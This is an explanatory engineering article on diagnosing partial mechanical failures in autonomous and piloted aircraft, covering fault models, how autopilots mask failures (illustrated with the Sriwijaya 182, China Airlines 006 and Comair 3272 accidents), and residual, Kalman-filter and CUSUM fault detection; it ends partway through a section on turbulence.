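# Partial mechanical failures in autonomous aircraft: why diagnosing a fault is harder than flying normally

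## Partial failures and the steps of handling one

Fault-tolerant flight control is the branch of control engineering for keeping an aircraft stable and usable after a component stops working properly. *Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues, 2010) defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its usual condition. Some faults disable a component completely. A partial failure leaves the component working in part, or leaves the aircraft flyable but changed. For example, the engine may give 60% of its power, or the elevator (the tail surface that pitches the nose up and down) may stick at an angle while the ailerons on the wings and the rudder on the fin still move.

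Pilots have sometimes coped with such faults without knowing what was wrong. On Delta Air Lines flight 1080, an elevator jammed at 19 degrees. The pilot had no indication of what had happened but managed to land safely using the remaining controls, according to Verhaegen and colleagues. An autonomous aircraft has nobody on board to improvise, and Fourlas and Karras (2021) point out in *A Survey on Fault Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control Methods* that a ground operator's help is usually limited and may come too late. The aircraft therefore has to be able to find the fault and adapt to it on its own.

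### Flying a healthy aircraft

An autopilot is a set of nested feedback loops. *Advanced model-based FDIR techniques for aerospace systems* (Zolghadri, 2012) describes an arrangement in which an outer guidance loop computes what the aircraft must do to follow its waypoints. A flight-control loop turns those demands into commands for the actuators, the devices that move control surfaces or drive rotors. A servo loop at each control surface then moves that surface to the commanded angle.

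In each pass through the flight-control loop, sensors measure rotation rates, accelerations, airspeed and altitude. An estimator combines these noisy readings into a state estimate, the best current figures for the aircraft's attitude, speed and rotation. The control law, a formula the designer normally fixes in advance, converts the difference between the desired and estimated states into commands. The actuators move, the aircraft responds, and the sensors measure the response.

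Nominal control means flying an undamaged aircraft that behaves as its designers modelled it. It is a well-posed problem because the model comes first. Near steady flight the usual one is

x′ = Ax + Bu

where x is the list of state variables, x′ is their rate of change and u is the list of commands. The matrix A describes how the aircraft moves when left alone, and B describes how strongly each actuator pushes it. Cai and Lovera (2025), in *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV*, work this way on a drone with eight lifting rotors, two forward-mounted rotors and ordinary control surfaces. They simplify its equations around steady level flight, set every loss of effectiveness to zero, and design the controller for that healthy machine. Only afterwards do they check whether the loop stays stable with up to half the force or turning moment missing. Gusts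 and modelling errors still make nominal control real work, but engineers can do that work on the ground, with A and B in hand.

### Kinds of fault

Most of the mechanical classes below follow the definitions in *Control Systems* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to manufacturers on showing that an airliner can survive control-system failures.

| Fault | Effect | Example of a cause |
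|---|---|---|
| Loss of effectiveness | The actuator produces only part of the commanded effect | Hydraulic leak, low supply voltage |
| Jam | The surface stays fixed in one position | Corroded bearing, ice, loose object |
| Runaway, or hardover | The surface moves without a command, sometimes to its stop | Jammed servo valve |
| Free-floating surface | The surface stops responding and trails in the airflow | Disconnected actuator |
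| Oscillation | The surface swings back and forth | Faulty electronics in the servo loop |
| Restricted travel | The surface moves, but not through its full range | Foreign object in the mechanism |
| Sensor bias | The reading is wrong by a constant amount | Miscalibrated gyroscope |
| Sensor drift | The error grows slowly | Gyroscope warming up |
| Frozen sensor | The reading stays at an old value | Blocked static-pressure port, which holds the altitude reading |
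| Partial thrust loss | The engine gives less power than the throttle setting calls for | Fouled spark plugs |
| Structural damage | Mass, lift or damping changes | Loss of part of a wing or tail |

These classes describe effects, and the cause can be a misleading guide to them. The FAA gives the example of a jammed valve inside the control system, which may cause the surface it feeds to run away. Faults also differ in timing. Verhaegen and colleagues distinguish abrupt faults from incipient ones, which develop gradually with age and are less severe but harder to detect, and from intermittent ones, which come and go, for instance because of damaged wiring.

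These failures are uncommon on airliners. The FAA estimates that control jams occur in service about once per million to once per ten million flight hours. That is still at least a hundred times the FAA's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one per billion hours. The FAA's rule and its European counterpart, EASA's *CS 25.671 General*, both require an airliner to be capable of continued safe flight and landing after any single control-system failure, and after control surfaces jam in positions they normally reach.

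### A model of the faulty aircraft

Engineers usually write an actuator fault as a change to the nominal equation:

x′ = Ax + B(Λu) + d

Λ is a diagonal matrix with one entry for each actuator. An entry of 1 means full effectiveness, 0 means no response to commands, and anything in between means a partial loss. In *Discrete Adaptive Control Allocation* (2021), for instance, a simulated aircraft loses 30% of its actuator effectiveness, so every diagonal entry is 0.7. The term d represents everything that pushes the aircraft without a command.

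For a single actuator, the same idea can be written as actual output = k × command + offset. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) sorts drone servo faults by k and the offset. A servo with a constant deviation has k = 1 and a fixed offset. A stuck servo has k = 0 and a fixed offset, a loose one has k = 0 and an offset that wanders, and a damaged one has k between 0 and 1. Real faults can combine these. The worst elevator fault in *Robust Auto-landing Control of an agile Regional Jet Using Fuzzy Q-learning* (2023) has k = 0.3 and an offset of −0.7°, so a command of 5° produces 0.8°, and a command of zero produces −0.7°.

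A jam therefore does two kinds of harm. Verhaegen and colleagues write the output of the actuators after a fault as Λu + (I − Λ)ū, where I is the identity matrix and ū holds the positions at which the faulty actuators have stuck. Put into the equation of motion, this gives

x′ = Ax + BΛu + B(I − Λ)ū

and the last term is part of d. If the rudder sticks at 10°, the aircraft loses the use of it and must also counter the yaw from 10° of rudder for the rest of the flight.

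Diagnosis is difficult because d is never zero, even on a healthy aircraft. *Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors* (Strack van Schijndel, Sun and de Visser, 2021) gives each of a drone's four rotors an effectiveness factor between 1 and 0, and its d includes aerodynamic moments, propeller imbalance and an off-centre load. A diagnostic system has to distinguish a fault that shows up mainly in d from all of these effects.

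Other faults fall outside the equation. Structural damage changes A and B. A sensor fault corrupts the measurements without changing the physics, but it still affects the aircraft because the control law computes commands from a wrong state. Faults can also invalidate simplifications that hold in normal flight. Designers commonly treat pitch separately from roll and yaw, but if one half of the elevator jams, moving the other half both pitches and rolls the aircraft.

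Even a fault that only scales a command can be dangerous. Verhaegen and colleagues simulate a simple unstable system, x′ = x + u, under a controller that adds 1.5 times the tracking error to 5 times its accumulated sum. The system follows a moving target at full effectiveness but becomes unstable after a 50% loss. If λ is the fraction of effectiveness that remains, the error obeys an oscillator equation with damping 1.5λ − 1, so oscillations die out only when λ is above two thirds. At one half, they grow, doubling about every five and a half seconds. The margin in this example is thin, and an aircraft that is stable by itself would tolerate a larger loss. Still, the control law was sound for the healthy system and did not change after the fault.

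### Why a partial failure can be harder than a total one

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Managing partial power loss after takeoff in single-engine aircraft* (2013) counts 242 partial power losses after takeoff between 2000 and 2010, nine of them fatal, compared with 75 complete engine failures, none fatal. A complete failure makes a forced landing inevitable, and pilots practise for it. After a partial loss, the pilot must decide whether to fly on or land immediately, without knowing whether the engine will recover, keep running at reduced power or stop.

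At the fatality rate of the partial losses, 75 complete failures would have produced about three fatal accidents, so a count of zero is only suggestive. The ATSB also names training as a possible cause, since partial power loss was not a specific item in the pilot syllabus. Individual accidents are also hard to attribute to the partial failure alone. In the crash that the ATSB's *Partial power loss created demanding, time-critical situation prior to fatal Serpentine accident* (2021) describes, the engine ran rough at about 300 feet but kept going, and the pilot turned left, slowed in a nose-high attitude and stalled. The pilot was also unfamiliar with the aircraft and had probably drunk heavily the night before.

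Two reasons for the difficulty do carry over to a machine, and both follow from the fault model. The first is that a fault can produce very little evidence. When an actuator weakens, the lost push is B(I − Λ)u, which is proportional to both the size of the loss and the command. If an aileron is at 90% effectiveness but barely moves in cruise, the loss has almost no effect on the aircraft's motion. The effect may become noticeable only when the aircraft needs the aileron, in a gust or a turn close to the ground.

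The right response also depends on how large the fault is, so a diagnosis of "partial engine failure" isn't enough to decide whether the aircraft can keep to its plan. *Active Fault Tolerant Flight Control System Design* (2016) simulates a drone that loses engine power in flight. When it loses 50% of its power, it still gets back onto its planned path partway through the level stretch. When it loses 70%, it cannot reach the planned altitude and has to cruise lower.

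A total failure can make an aircraft far harder to fly than a partial one does. United Airlines flight 232 lost its hydraulics and with them every control surface. The crew steered with the throttles of the two wing engines to a crash landing that 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Their problem was how little control they had left, whereas the difficulty in a partial failure is working out what has happened and what to do about it.

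### From detection to a new flight plan

In nominal control, A and B are known, and only the command changes over time. After a fault, Λ and d are unknown, and the aircraft has to estimate them from measurements while it continues to fly.

The first step is detection, which means deciding that some fault is present. The usual evidence is a residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value expected from a model or another sensor. Isolation is deciding which component is at fault, and identification is estimating the type and size of the fault. These three steps make up diagnosis. Reconfiguration then changes the control law or the use of the actuators, and replanning changes the route, altitude or landing site. In Zolghadri's scheme, replanning becomes necessary when the remaining control resources are too limited for reconfiguration alone.

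A simulation in *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) shows most of the sequence in a few seconds of flight. The rudder sticks at a constant deflection 1.5 seconds into the run, and the accelerations predicted by the onboard model begin to drift from the measured ones. Once this difference, the residual, passes a threshold, the software starts updating the model, which serves as both isolation and identification. The allocator, which divides the required turning moments among the surfaces, then shifts the work to the healthy ones. After a short disturbance, the aircraft follows its commands again.

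Controllers that take a diagnosis as an input show most clearly how much it must contain. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes jams of two ailerons and a rudder with six numbers, two for each surface. One is a flag for whether the surface is stuck, and the other is the angle at which it stuck. Isolation sets the flags, and identification gives the angles.

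Passive fault-tolerant control avoids diagnosis by using a single fixed control law robust enough to tolerate the faults its designers anticipated. Verhaegen and colleagues object that it handles only a narrow set of faults, often mild ones, and that this robustness reduces performance on every normal flight. Active fault-tolerant control, which changes the controller after a fault, can handle more, but it has to diagnose the fault in time.

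### The time budget

The condition on an active system is simple to write:

detection + isolation + identification + reconfiguration + replanning < time until the aircraft is unrecoverable

Unlike the earlier steps, replanning can sometimes wait until the aircraft is stable again. The time available then depends on how much height, fuel or battery charge is left to reach a landing site.

*An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) derives the limit for groups of vehicles in general. If the old control law no longer stabilises the faulty vehicle, its state grows exponentially, and the longest tolerable delay is the time the state takes to reach its maximum allowed value. In the simplest case, a deviation x₀ that grows at rate σ reaches a limit x_max after (1/σ) ln(x_max/x₀). At the growth rate of the unstable example above, 0.125 per second, a deviation takes about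 18 seconds to grow tenfold. At ten times that rate, it takes about 1.8 seconds. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of x_max/x₀, halving the initial deviation adds only 5.5 seconds in the slow case and about half a second in the fast one.

For airliners, the FAA applies the same sum to human pilots: delay = recognition + reaction + operation of any disconnect device. Recognition should normally count as at least one second, and reaction counts as three seconds in automatic flight above 1,000 feet. Meanwhile, the aircraft must stay within limits that include a bank angle of 90°. The FAA asks manufacturers to assume jams at certain aileron positions, including the one that holds a steady roll of 12 degrees per second. An aircraft rolling unopposed at that rate from wings level would pass 90° after 7.5 seconds. Recognition and reaction take four of those seconds, during which the aircraft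 rolls 48 degrees, and the recovery still has to stop the roll. The real figure varies with the aircraft, since roll takes time to build. Just before touchdown there may be no time to respond, and the FAA lets manufacturers leave out jams in those last moments if they have reduced the risk as far as practical.

Software reacts faster than a pilot, but small aircraft also go out of control faster. A quadrotor has no spare rotor, so it has little time to change its control strategy after losing one. Strack van Schijndel and colleagues made a quadrotor throw off a propeller in flight 26 times, and their detector took roughly 30 to 130 milliseconds to detect the loss. In one flight, detection took a tenth of a second. The controller then stopped correcting yaw and levelled the drone while it spun at 2,000 degrees per second or more, the limit of what its gyroscope could measure. Losing a whole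 propeller is also the easy case for a detector, because the loss is sudden and total.

Diagnosis also happens in stages. According to Verhaegen and colleagues, it usually takes some time to gather enough data to detect a fault, and longer to determine where it is and how large. Throughout that time, the controller has to keep the aircraft stable using partial and possibly wrong information.

Much of the research on reconfiguration skips this interval. Cai and Lovera assume perfect fault information, and *Innovative Gain Reconfiguration for Active Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (2024) assumes that a separate system detects and isolates a jam within 0.1 seconds. This is a fair way to study half of the problem, but the results apply only once the diagnosis is right and on time. Verhaegen and colleagues warn that a diagnosis method and a control method may not work together if each was designed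 as if the other were perfect, and that a misread diagnosis can itself destabilize the aircraft. Flight demonstrations of the whole process are recent. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports the first quadrotor to combine failure detection, fault-tolerant control and replanning in unfamiliar, cluttered surroundings.

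## How a working autopilot hides a failure

The time budget starts when a fault occurs, but detection cannot begin until some signal changes. An autopilot can keep the signals people usually watch, such as bank angle, heading and altitude, looking normal for most of that time, because it corrects them when a fault disturbs them. This effect is called masking. The change appears instead in the control effort, meaning how hard the actuators have to work to keep the flight path normal.

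### Why the error returns to zero

Masking is strongest in controllers with integral action, which respond to the accumulated error as well as the present one. For bank angle, a simple version is

u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt

where e is the difference between the desired and actual bank angle, u is the aileron command, and K_p and K_i are fixed gains. The integral stops changing only when e is zero. If a fault adds a constant rolling moment, the aircraft starts to bank, and the integral grows until the ailerons cancel the moment. In the notation of the fault model, with one actuator of strength b and remaining effectiveness λ, the balance is bλu + d = 0. The bank angle is then back where it started, while the command has settled at u = −d/(bλ).

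A weakened actuator, like an outside push, shows up as a change in the autopilot's steady command. Suppose the ailerons hold a steady 10% deflection to balance a load on one side, then lose half their effectiveness. After a brief disturbance, the command settles at 20% and the wings are level again.

Designers include integral action so that an aircraft can hold its attitude despite uneven fuel or a slightly bent surface, without anyone measuring either. But it cancels the effect of a fault in the same way.

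### Fifty seconds of normal flight

In a simplified example, an aircraft is flying wings level when a rolling moment starts to build, as could happen if an engine slowly lost power on one side. The moment grows each second by 2% of aileron authority, which is the largest moment the ailerons can produce. The autopilot's integral term adds 4% of full aileron per second for each degree of bank error, and full aileron produces a roll acceleration of 12 degrees per second squared. The example ignores the natural damping that slows a real aircraft's roll.

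Because the disturbance keeps growing, the error does not quite return to zero. The integral has to grow by 2% per second to keep up, which takes a constant error of half a degree. After the first few seconds, the flight looks like this:

| Time | Disturbing moment | Aileron command | Bank angle | Roll rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 40% | 40% | 0.5° | 0 |
| 40 s | 80% | 80% | 0.5° | 0 |
| 50 s | 100% | 100% | 0.5° | 0 |
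| 55 s | 110% | 100% | 5.5° | 3° per second |
| 60 s | 120% | 100% | about 40° | 12° per second |

The ailerons saturate at 50 seconds. The part of the moment they can't oppose then grows from zero, and after t seconds it has added 0.04t³ degrees of bank. The aircraft departs from controlled flight within about ten seconds.

Bank angle and roll rate showed almost no sign of the fault until it was too late, since half a degree of bank is easy to miss in light turbulence. Nearly all the information was in the aileron command. Anyone plotting it at 20 seconds could have seen the trend and worked out when the ailerons would reach their limit. The aircraft was also steadily losing its ability to counter gusts, and at 45 seconds it could not have countered one that needed 15% of aileron authority.

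Switching the autopilot off is worse than letting it saturate. If it disconnects at 45 seconds and the ailerons return to centre, the rolling moment they were countering, equal to 90% of their full authority, acts unopposed, and the aircraft banks 50° in three seconds. In the three seconds after saturation, it would bank about one degree further. An autonomous aircraft can run into the same problem by switching to a backup controller whose integral term starts at zero.

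### Sriwijaya Air flight 182

On 9 January 2021, a Boeing 737-500 climbing out of Jakarta rolled left during a right turn and dived into the sea, killing all 62 people on board. The trouble began with friction or binding in the mechanism of the right thrust lever, according to Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, whose final report AeroInside quotes at length in *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021, lost height*.

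The autothrottle moves both thrust levers to hold a selected speed. At about 8,000 feet the aircraft needed less thrust, and the left lever moved back but the right one did not. The autothrottle then pulled the left lever back further than normal to reduce the total thrust. The airspeed settled at about 238 knots, probably within a couple of knots of what the crew had selected, so it did not reveal the stuck lever.

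That correction created a second problem, which the autopilot also masked. With more thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to yaw and roll left. The autopilot was commanding a right turn onto a heading of 075°, and it countered the imbalance with the ailerons and spoilers (panels on top of the wing that help the aircraft roll). The table combines the KNKT's figures with those in *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*. Engine speed is given as N1, the fan's rotation speed as a percentage of a reference speed.

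| Time since the left lever began to move | Left engine | Right engine | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 92.3% | 91.8% | about 20° right |
| 39 s | 81.5% | 91.8% | 15° right |
| 60 s | 67.5% | 91.8% | 15° right |
| 68 s | 59.3% | 91.8% | wings level |
| 74 s | 49% | 91.8% | 7° left |
| 83 s | 35.1% | 91.8% | 37° left |

The left engine eventually fell to 34%, according to FlightGlobal (2022). The bank angle changed by only about 5° in the first minute, then by 52° over the next 23 seconds. At the 60-second mark, the right aileron was up 5.8°, about the most the autopilot could command, and the control wheel was 19° to the right. The wheel was in the same position 19 seconds later, when the aircraft was in a 24° left bank. The autopilot had therefore reached its aileron limit well before the first cockpit warning, which sounded at 37° of left bank.

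The aircraft had a cruise thrust split monitor for this situation, which switches off the autothrottle when the two engines' thrust differs and a spoiler has deflected by at least 2.5°. Boeing calculated a deflection of 3.7° at the 60-second mark, enough to trigger the monitor, but the autothrottle did not disengage until 30 seconds later. The KNKT thinks the spoiler signal reaching the computer may have been too low. Incorrect rigging (the mechanical adjustment of the spoiler or its sensor), a faulty sensor or a damaged linkage could explain that, but the investigators could not determine which. The flight recorder did not store spoiler positions, so Boeing's figure assumes normal rigging.

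In Satcom Guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022), the avionics engineer Peter Lemme argues that the autopilot would have had enough roll authority left to keep control if the monitor had acted on time. The aileron position suggests that less roll authority remained than he argues, although timely action would at least have stopped the left engine from losing more thrust.

Two seconds after the bank-angle warning, the captain disengaged the autopilot, which removed the aileron and spoiler deflection opposing the imbalance. The captain then turned the wheel left for about four seconds, adding to the left roll. The autopilot's correction had been visible in the position of the wheel, but it probably misled the captain. According to the KNKT, the captain had not been watching the attitude display and may have felt the wheel deflected to the right, and so assumed that the aircraft was rolling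 too far right. The wheel would normally return to neutral once a turn was under way, but a wheel held to the right didn't look obviously wrong during a right turn.

### Faults that never reached the maintenance log

Pilots had reported 65 autothrottle problems on this aircraft since 2013, and 61 differences between the two engines' readings. Nearly half of the autothrottle repairs consisted of cleaning electrical connectors. Engineers then ran the built-in test and stopped looking when it showed "no faults". The KNKT later examined the autothrottle computer and servo and ruled them out as the cause. Nobody had inspected the mechanical path from the thrust levers down to the equipment bay, where the friction probably was.

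Flight data also showed seven earlier flights on which the levers had split. According to Satcom Guru, on five of them the right lever came free without any action by the pilots, and neither pilot noticed. On 15 March 2020, with the same captain in command, the copilot realised that the aircraft would not turn right. It reached a left bank of 41° before the crew recovered. On 7 January 2021, two days before the accident, the pilots noticed the levers only after they saw that the fuel was unbalanced.

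The two engines were burning fuel at different rates, and nothing corrected the difference because neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle controls fuel balance. A fault can show in quantities the feedback loops don't control, even when the controlled ones look normal. But none of the seven crews made an entry in the maintenance log, so the engineers never learned that the levers were splitting in flight.

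### China Airlines flight 006

In February 1985, the crew of a Boeing 747SP over the Pacific knew that an engine had failed, but not how close the autopilot was to its limit. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives an unusually clear record of a controller running out of authority.

At 41,000 feet, the outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three, and about a minute and a half later it flamed out. The autopilot countered the uneven thrust with ailerons and spoilers, but it could not use the rudder, which is more effective for this. Before the flameout, the control wheel had settled at about 7° to the left. It reached about 20° within half a minute of the flameout and 22.9°, the most the autopilot could apply, a little over half a minute after that. Until then, the aircraft stayed in a left bank of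 about 3°. Its heading changed by only about 4° in nearly three minutes.

Fifteen seconds after the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft had rolled from its slight left bank to wings level. The bank reached 23° to the right after 50 seconds and 64° after 67 seconds, when the captain disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft rolled all the way over and fell to about 9,500 feet before the captain regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

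Airspeed was the only ordinary instrument reading that gave a warning. It fell from 251 to 225 knots during the slow phase of the upset. The force on a control surface varies with the square of airspeed, so by the end the same wheel angle produced about a fifth less force. The captain concentrated on the falling speed rather than the roll, and disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The NTSB notes that the only other sign of the worsening situation was the control wheel, which was not part of the captain's regular instrument scan.

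The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. It added that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The engine failure alone was manageable. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and continued to their destination.

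### Ice on the wings

Ice can produce the same sequence without any component failing. On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, was in a left turn at 4,000 feet near Monroe, Michigan, when its autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled almost upside down and dived to the ground, killing all 29 people on board (Flight Safety Foundation, 1999).

According to the official account summarised in the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, ice on the wings and a low airspeed with the flaps retracted reduced lift and increased drag, and the aircraft went out of control after the autopilot disconnected automatically. The NTSB's *Comair Findings* include the disconnection among the factors in the roll, along with local airflow separation and uneven engine power. The pilots had not switched on the de-icing boots on the wings' leading edges, probably because they did not perceive significant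 ice.

The autopilot had been flying the turn until it disconnected, so the pilots took over an aircraft that was already hard to control. Ice is less straightforward than a stuck thrust lever, however, because an iced wing can lose lift abruptly. The control effort may then give much less warning than it did on the 747.

### Monitoring the control effort

Monitoring the autopilot's control inputs as well as the flight path can reveal a hidden failure. On both jets, the wheel position showed the problem while the bank angle still looked acceptable. Software has an advantage over a pilot because it already has every command in memory and can monitor them continuously, while a pilot has to divide their attention. It could also compare the command with the actuator's limit and estimate how long the remaining control authority will last.

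But effort also rises for ordinary reasons. A gust or the start of a turn requires a burst of aileron. In a slow climb, a control surface has to deflect further to produce the same moment, and a propeller aircraft at high power may need steady rudder to fly straight. The Sriwijaya aircraft was climbing and turning, which made its wheel position harder to interpret.

Averaging over several seconds removes most gusts but little of the effect of a long climb. A better method is to calculate the effort a healthy aircraft would need at the same speed, thrust and bank angle, and treat the difference between that and the actual effort as a residual. Another is to require a second piece of evidence, as the 737's monitor did by combining spoiler deflection with a difference in thrust. However, waiting for stronger evidence leaves less time to respond. In the worked example, an alarm at 30% effort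 leaves 35 seconds before saturation, while an alarm at 80%, set high to avoid false alarms, leaves ten.

A large autopilot correction also doesn't show what caused it. In a 2023 incident investigated by the ATSB, a pilot held the rudder trim control fully left while waiting for the cabin door to open. The autopilot countered the yaw with more and more right aileron, much as it would have for a weak engine. Both pilots checked their instruments and saw nothing abnormal, although the aircraft was starting to bank left.

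An effort monitor depends on its own sensors. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2022) ordered repeated tests on older 737s because a failed spoiler sensor could disable the thrust split monitor without anyone knowing until maintenance. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) addressed another problem on the 737-300 and -400, where the tolerances allowed in rigging the flight controls could keep the spoilers from moving far enough to trigger the monitor.

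## Detecting a fault: residuals, thresholds and delay

Comparing the autopilot's effort with the effort a healthy aircraft would need is an example of a general method called model-based detection. Onboard software gives a mathematical model of a healthy component the same commands as the real one. It subtracts the model's output from the sensor's reading to get the residual, then tests whether the residual is large enough, or has lasted long enough, to count as a fault. Engineers call this analytical redundancy because a calculation takes the place of a second piece of hardware.

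Suppose a healthy elevator closes 63% of the gap to its commanded angle every tenth of a second. If the command jumps from 0° to 5°, the model predicts an angle of 3.2° after a tenth of a second. If the real elevator has jammed at 0°, the residual is then −3.2° and soon approaches −5°. But if the command stays at 0°, the residual does too, and the jam can't be detected, like the fault in the weakened aileron that barely moves in cruise. ADDSAFE, a European fault-detection research project involving Airbus, therefore simulated a turn to reveal an elevator stuck at zero, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*.

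### Building the residual

A model driven by commands alone works for a single actuator but not for long on a whole aircraft. A gust moves the aircraft and not the model, so the two drift apart. An observer is a model that uses the sensor readings to correct itself:

x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, y is the set of sensor readings, and C converts a state into the readings that state should produce. The term in brackets is the residual, and L sets how strongly the residual corrects the estimate.

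The correction that removes harmless errors also removes some of the evidence of a fault. For a single variable with no natural tendency to return to a fixed value, a fault that adds a constant unmodelled rate f leaves a residual of f/L, so doubling L halves the residual. If the sensor develops a constant bias, the estimate moves to the biased reading and the residual falls to zero. If the sensor drifts by 0.01° per second and L is 1 per second, the residual never exceeds 0.01°, however far the reading drifts. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of anomalies in drones' state estimates, cites earlier work that found drifting and stuck sensors particularly hard to detect.

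A Kalman filter is an observer that recalculates the strength of the correction at every sample. It predicts the next reading, and the difference between the actual reading and the prediction is the innovation:

ν = y − Cx̂, with variance S = CPCᵀ + R

P is the uncertainty of the predicted state and R is the variance of the sensor noise. The filter then adds Kν to the estimate, where K = PCᵀS⁻¹. If the predicted elevator angle has a variance of 0.01 square degrees and the sensor noise has a variance of 0.03, then S is 0.04 and the innovation has a standard deviation of 0.2°. An innovation of 0.8° is four standard deviations from zero. K is 0.25, so the estimate moves by a quarter of that, or 0.2°.

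Innovations are useful for detection because, if the model is right, they average zero and each one is independent of the last. Any lasting pattern therefore suggests that something has changed. Detection filters have used innovations since the early 1970s, according to Zolghadri (2017), in *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems*. The designer has to choose R and a second setting, Q, which is the amount of unmodelled disturbance to expect and so determines how fast P grows between samples. Engineers usually choose R and Q for the best estimate, but Efimov, Zolghadri and Simon (2013), in *Improving Fault Detection by Extended Kalman Filter Adjustment for Oscillatory Failure Case*, choose them for the best detection. The two aims conflict because a filter with a large Q follows the measurements closely, including the effects of any fault.

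Another approach is to estimate the component's parameters and test those. Zolghadri models a control surface as

y(k) = a·y(k − 1) + b·u(k − d)

where y is its position, u is the command and d is a delay, and updates a and b at each sample. If the surface stops obeying commands, b falls towards zero. This method also depends on the surface being in use. When neither command nor position changes, the data contain no information about b and the calculation can become numerically unstable, so the software can pause the updates until the surface moves again.

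Whatever the method, the residual also responds to disturbances. Once the designer has cancelled the effect of the known commands, Marcos, Peñín and Caramagno, in *Model-Based FDIR*, write what remains as

residual = F(G_f f + G_d d)

where f is the fault, d is the disturbance, G_f and G_d describe how each affects the measurements, and F is the filter that the designer chooses. F should pass the first term and block the second. If G_f and G_d are the same, that is impossible, because a filter that blocks a gust also blocks a fault that pushes the aircraft in the same way. A designer may still be able to separate them if they act at different frequencies, and much of the design method in the paper consists of specifying those frequencies.

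### Thresholds and confirmation

The simplest test raises an alarm when the residual crosses a threshold. Suppose a healthy residual is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the software takes 50 independent samples a second, and a fault shifts the residual's average by a fixed amount.

A sample has about a 0.006% chance of falling more than 4σ from zero in either direction. An hour contains 180,000 samples, so the test produces about 11 false alarms an hour.

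A common remedy is to require several exceedances in a row. Five in a row practically never happen by chance, but the requirement also delays the detection of real faults. A 4σ fault centres the residual on the threshold, so each sample has an even chance of exceeding it, and five exceedances in a row take 62 samples on average, or 1.2 seconds. Under a 2σ fault, each sample has only a 2.3% chance, and the average wait is 39 days.

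| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a 4σ fault | Average delay for a 2σ fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample beyond 4σ | 5 minutes | 0.04 s | 0.9 s |
| Five in a row beyond 4σ | Practically unlimited | 1.2 s | 39 days |
| Five in a row beyond 2.3σ | About 1,250 hours | 0.11 s | 3.9 s |
| Cumulative sum | At least 1,000 hours | 0.05 s | 0.19 s |

The 4σ threshold with five confirmations is a poor design because it gives up much sensitivity to prevent false alarms that would hardly ever occur even at a lower threshold. The same rule becomes usable at 2.3σ.

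Airbus airliners use this kind of rule to detect a runaway control surface, Zolghadri explains. The monitor compares the electric current measured at the surface's servo valve with the current expected from the command and the surface's position. It raises an alarm when the difference stays above a threshold for a set confirmation time. The surface keeps moving during that time. At 20 degrees per second, it would travel 2 degrees in a tenth of a second, and the monitor has to act before the surface is more than a few degrees from where it should be.

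### Adding up the evidence

The five-in-a-row rule discards most of the information in the residual. A sample at 2.2σ counts for nothing, and a single low sample resets the count. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses every sample. To detect a shift of size μ, it keeps a running total:

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + (μ/σ²)(r_k − μ/2))

and raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. The added term is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the residual r_k is with the fault, divided by how probable it is without. On a healthy component the total falls by μ²/2σ² per sample on average, and the max keeps returning it to zero. After a fault, it rises by the same amount per sample.

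The average delay is therefore about h divided by μ²/2σ². *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the matching result for false alarms, which are on average at least e^h samples apart. If N is the average number of samples the designer wants between false alarms, setting h = ln N gives

delay ≈ ln N / (μ²/2σ²)

One false alarm per 1,000 hours means N = 180 million and ln N = 19. For a 2σ fault, μ²/2σ² is 2, so the delay is about 9.5 samples, or 0.19 seconds, which is a twentieth of the delay of the better five-in-a-row rule. A second sum with the sign reversed detects faults in the other direction and adds less than a hundredth of a second to the delay if the overall false-alarm limit stays the same.

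*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that, in this setting, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for any fixed limit on false alarms. According to the formula, making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 0.07 seconds to the delay for a 2σ fault, but each time the fault's size is halved, the delay quadruples, to 0.76 seconds at 1σ and 3 seconds at 0.5σ.

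However, the designer has to choose μ in advance. If the actual shift is less than half of μ, the total still tends to fall, and the test rarely detects the fault. The designer can cover a range of shift sizes by running several sums, each with a different μ.

### Turbulence and model error

These figures are correct only if each sample adds new evidence, and in flight it often doesn't. A gust may push the residual to one side for a second or more, so 50 successive samples largely repeat one another.

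Suppose, as an extreme case, that the residual takes a random value, holds it for one second, and then jumps to another. Each sample still has the same Gaussian distribution, but requiring five exceedances in a row now makes no difference, because one exceedance guarantees the next 49. With a 4σ threshold, false alarms come every 4.4 hours instead of practically never. The CUSUM tuned to a 2σ fault raises a false alarm about every eight seconds instead of every 1,000 hours, because any value above about 1.2σ, held for a second, takes the total from zero to its limit.

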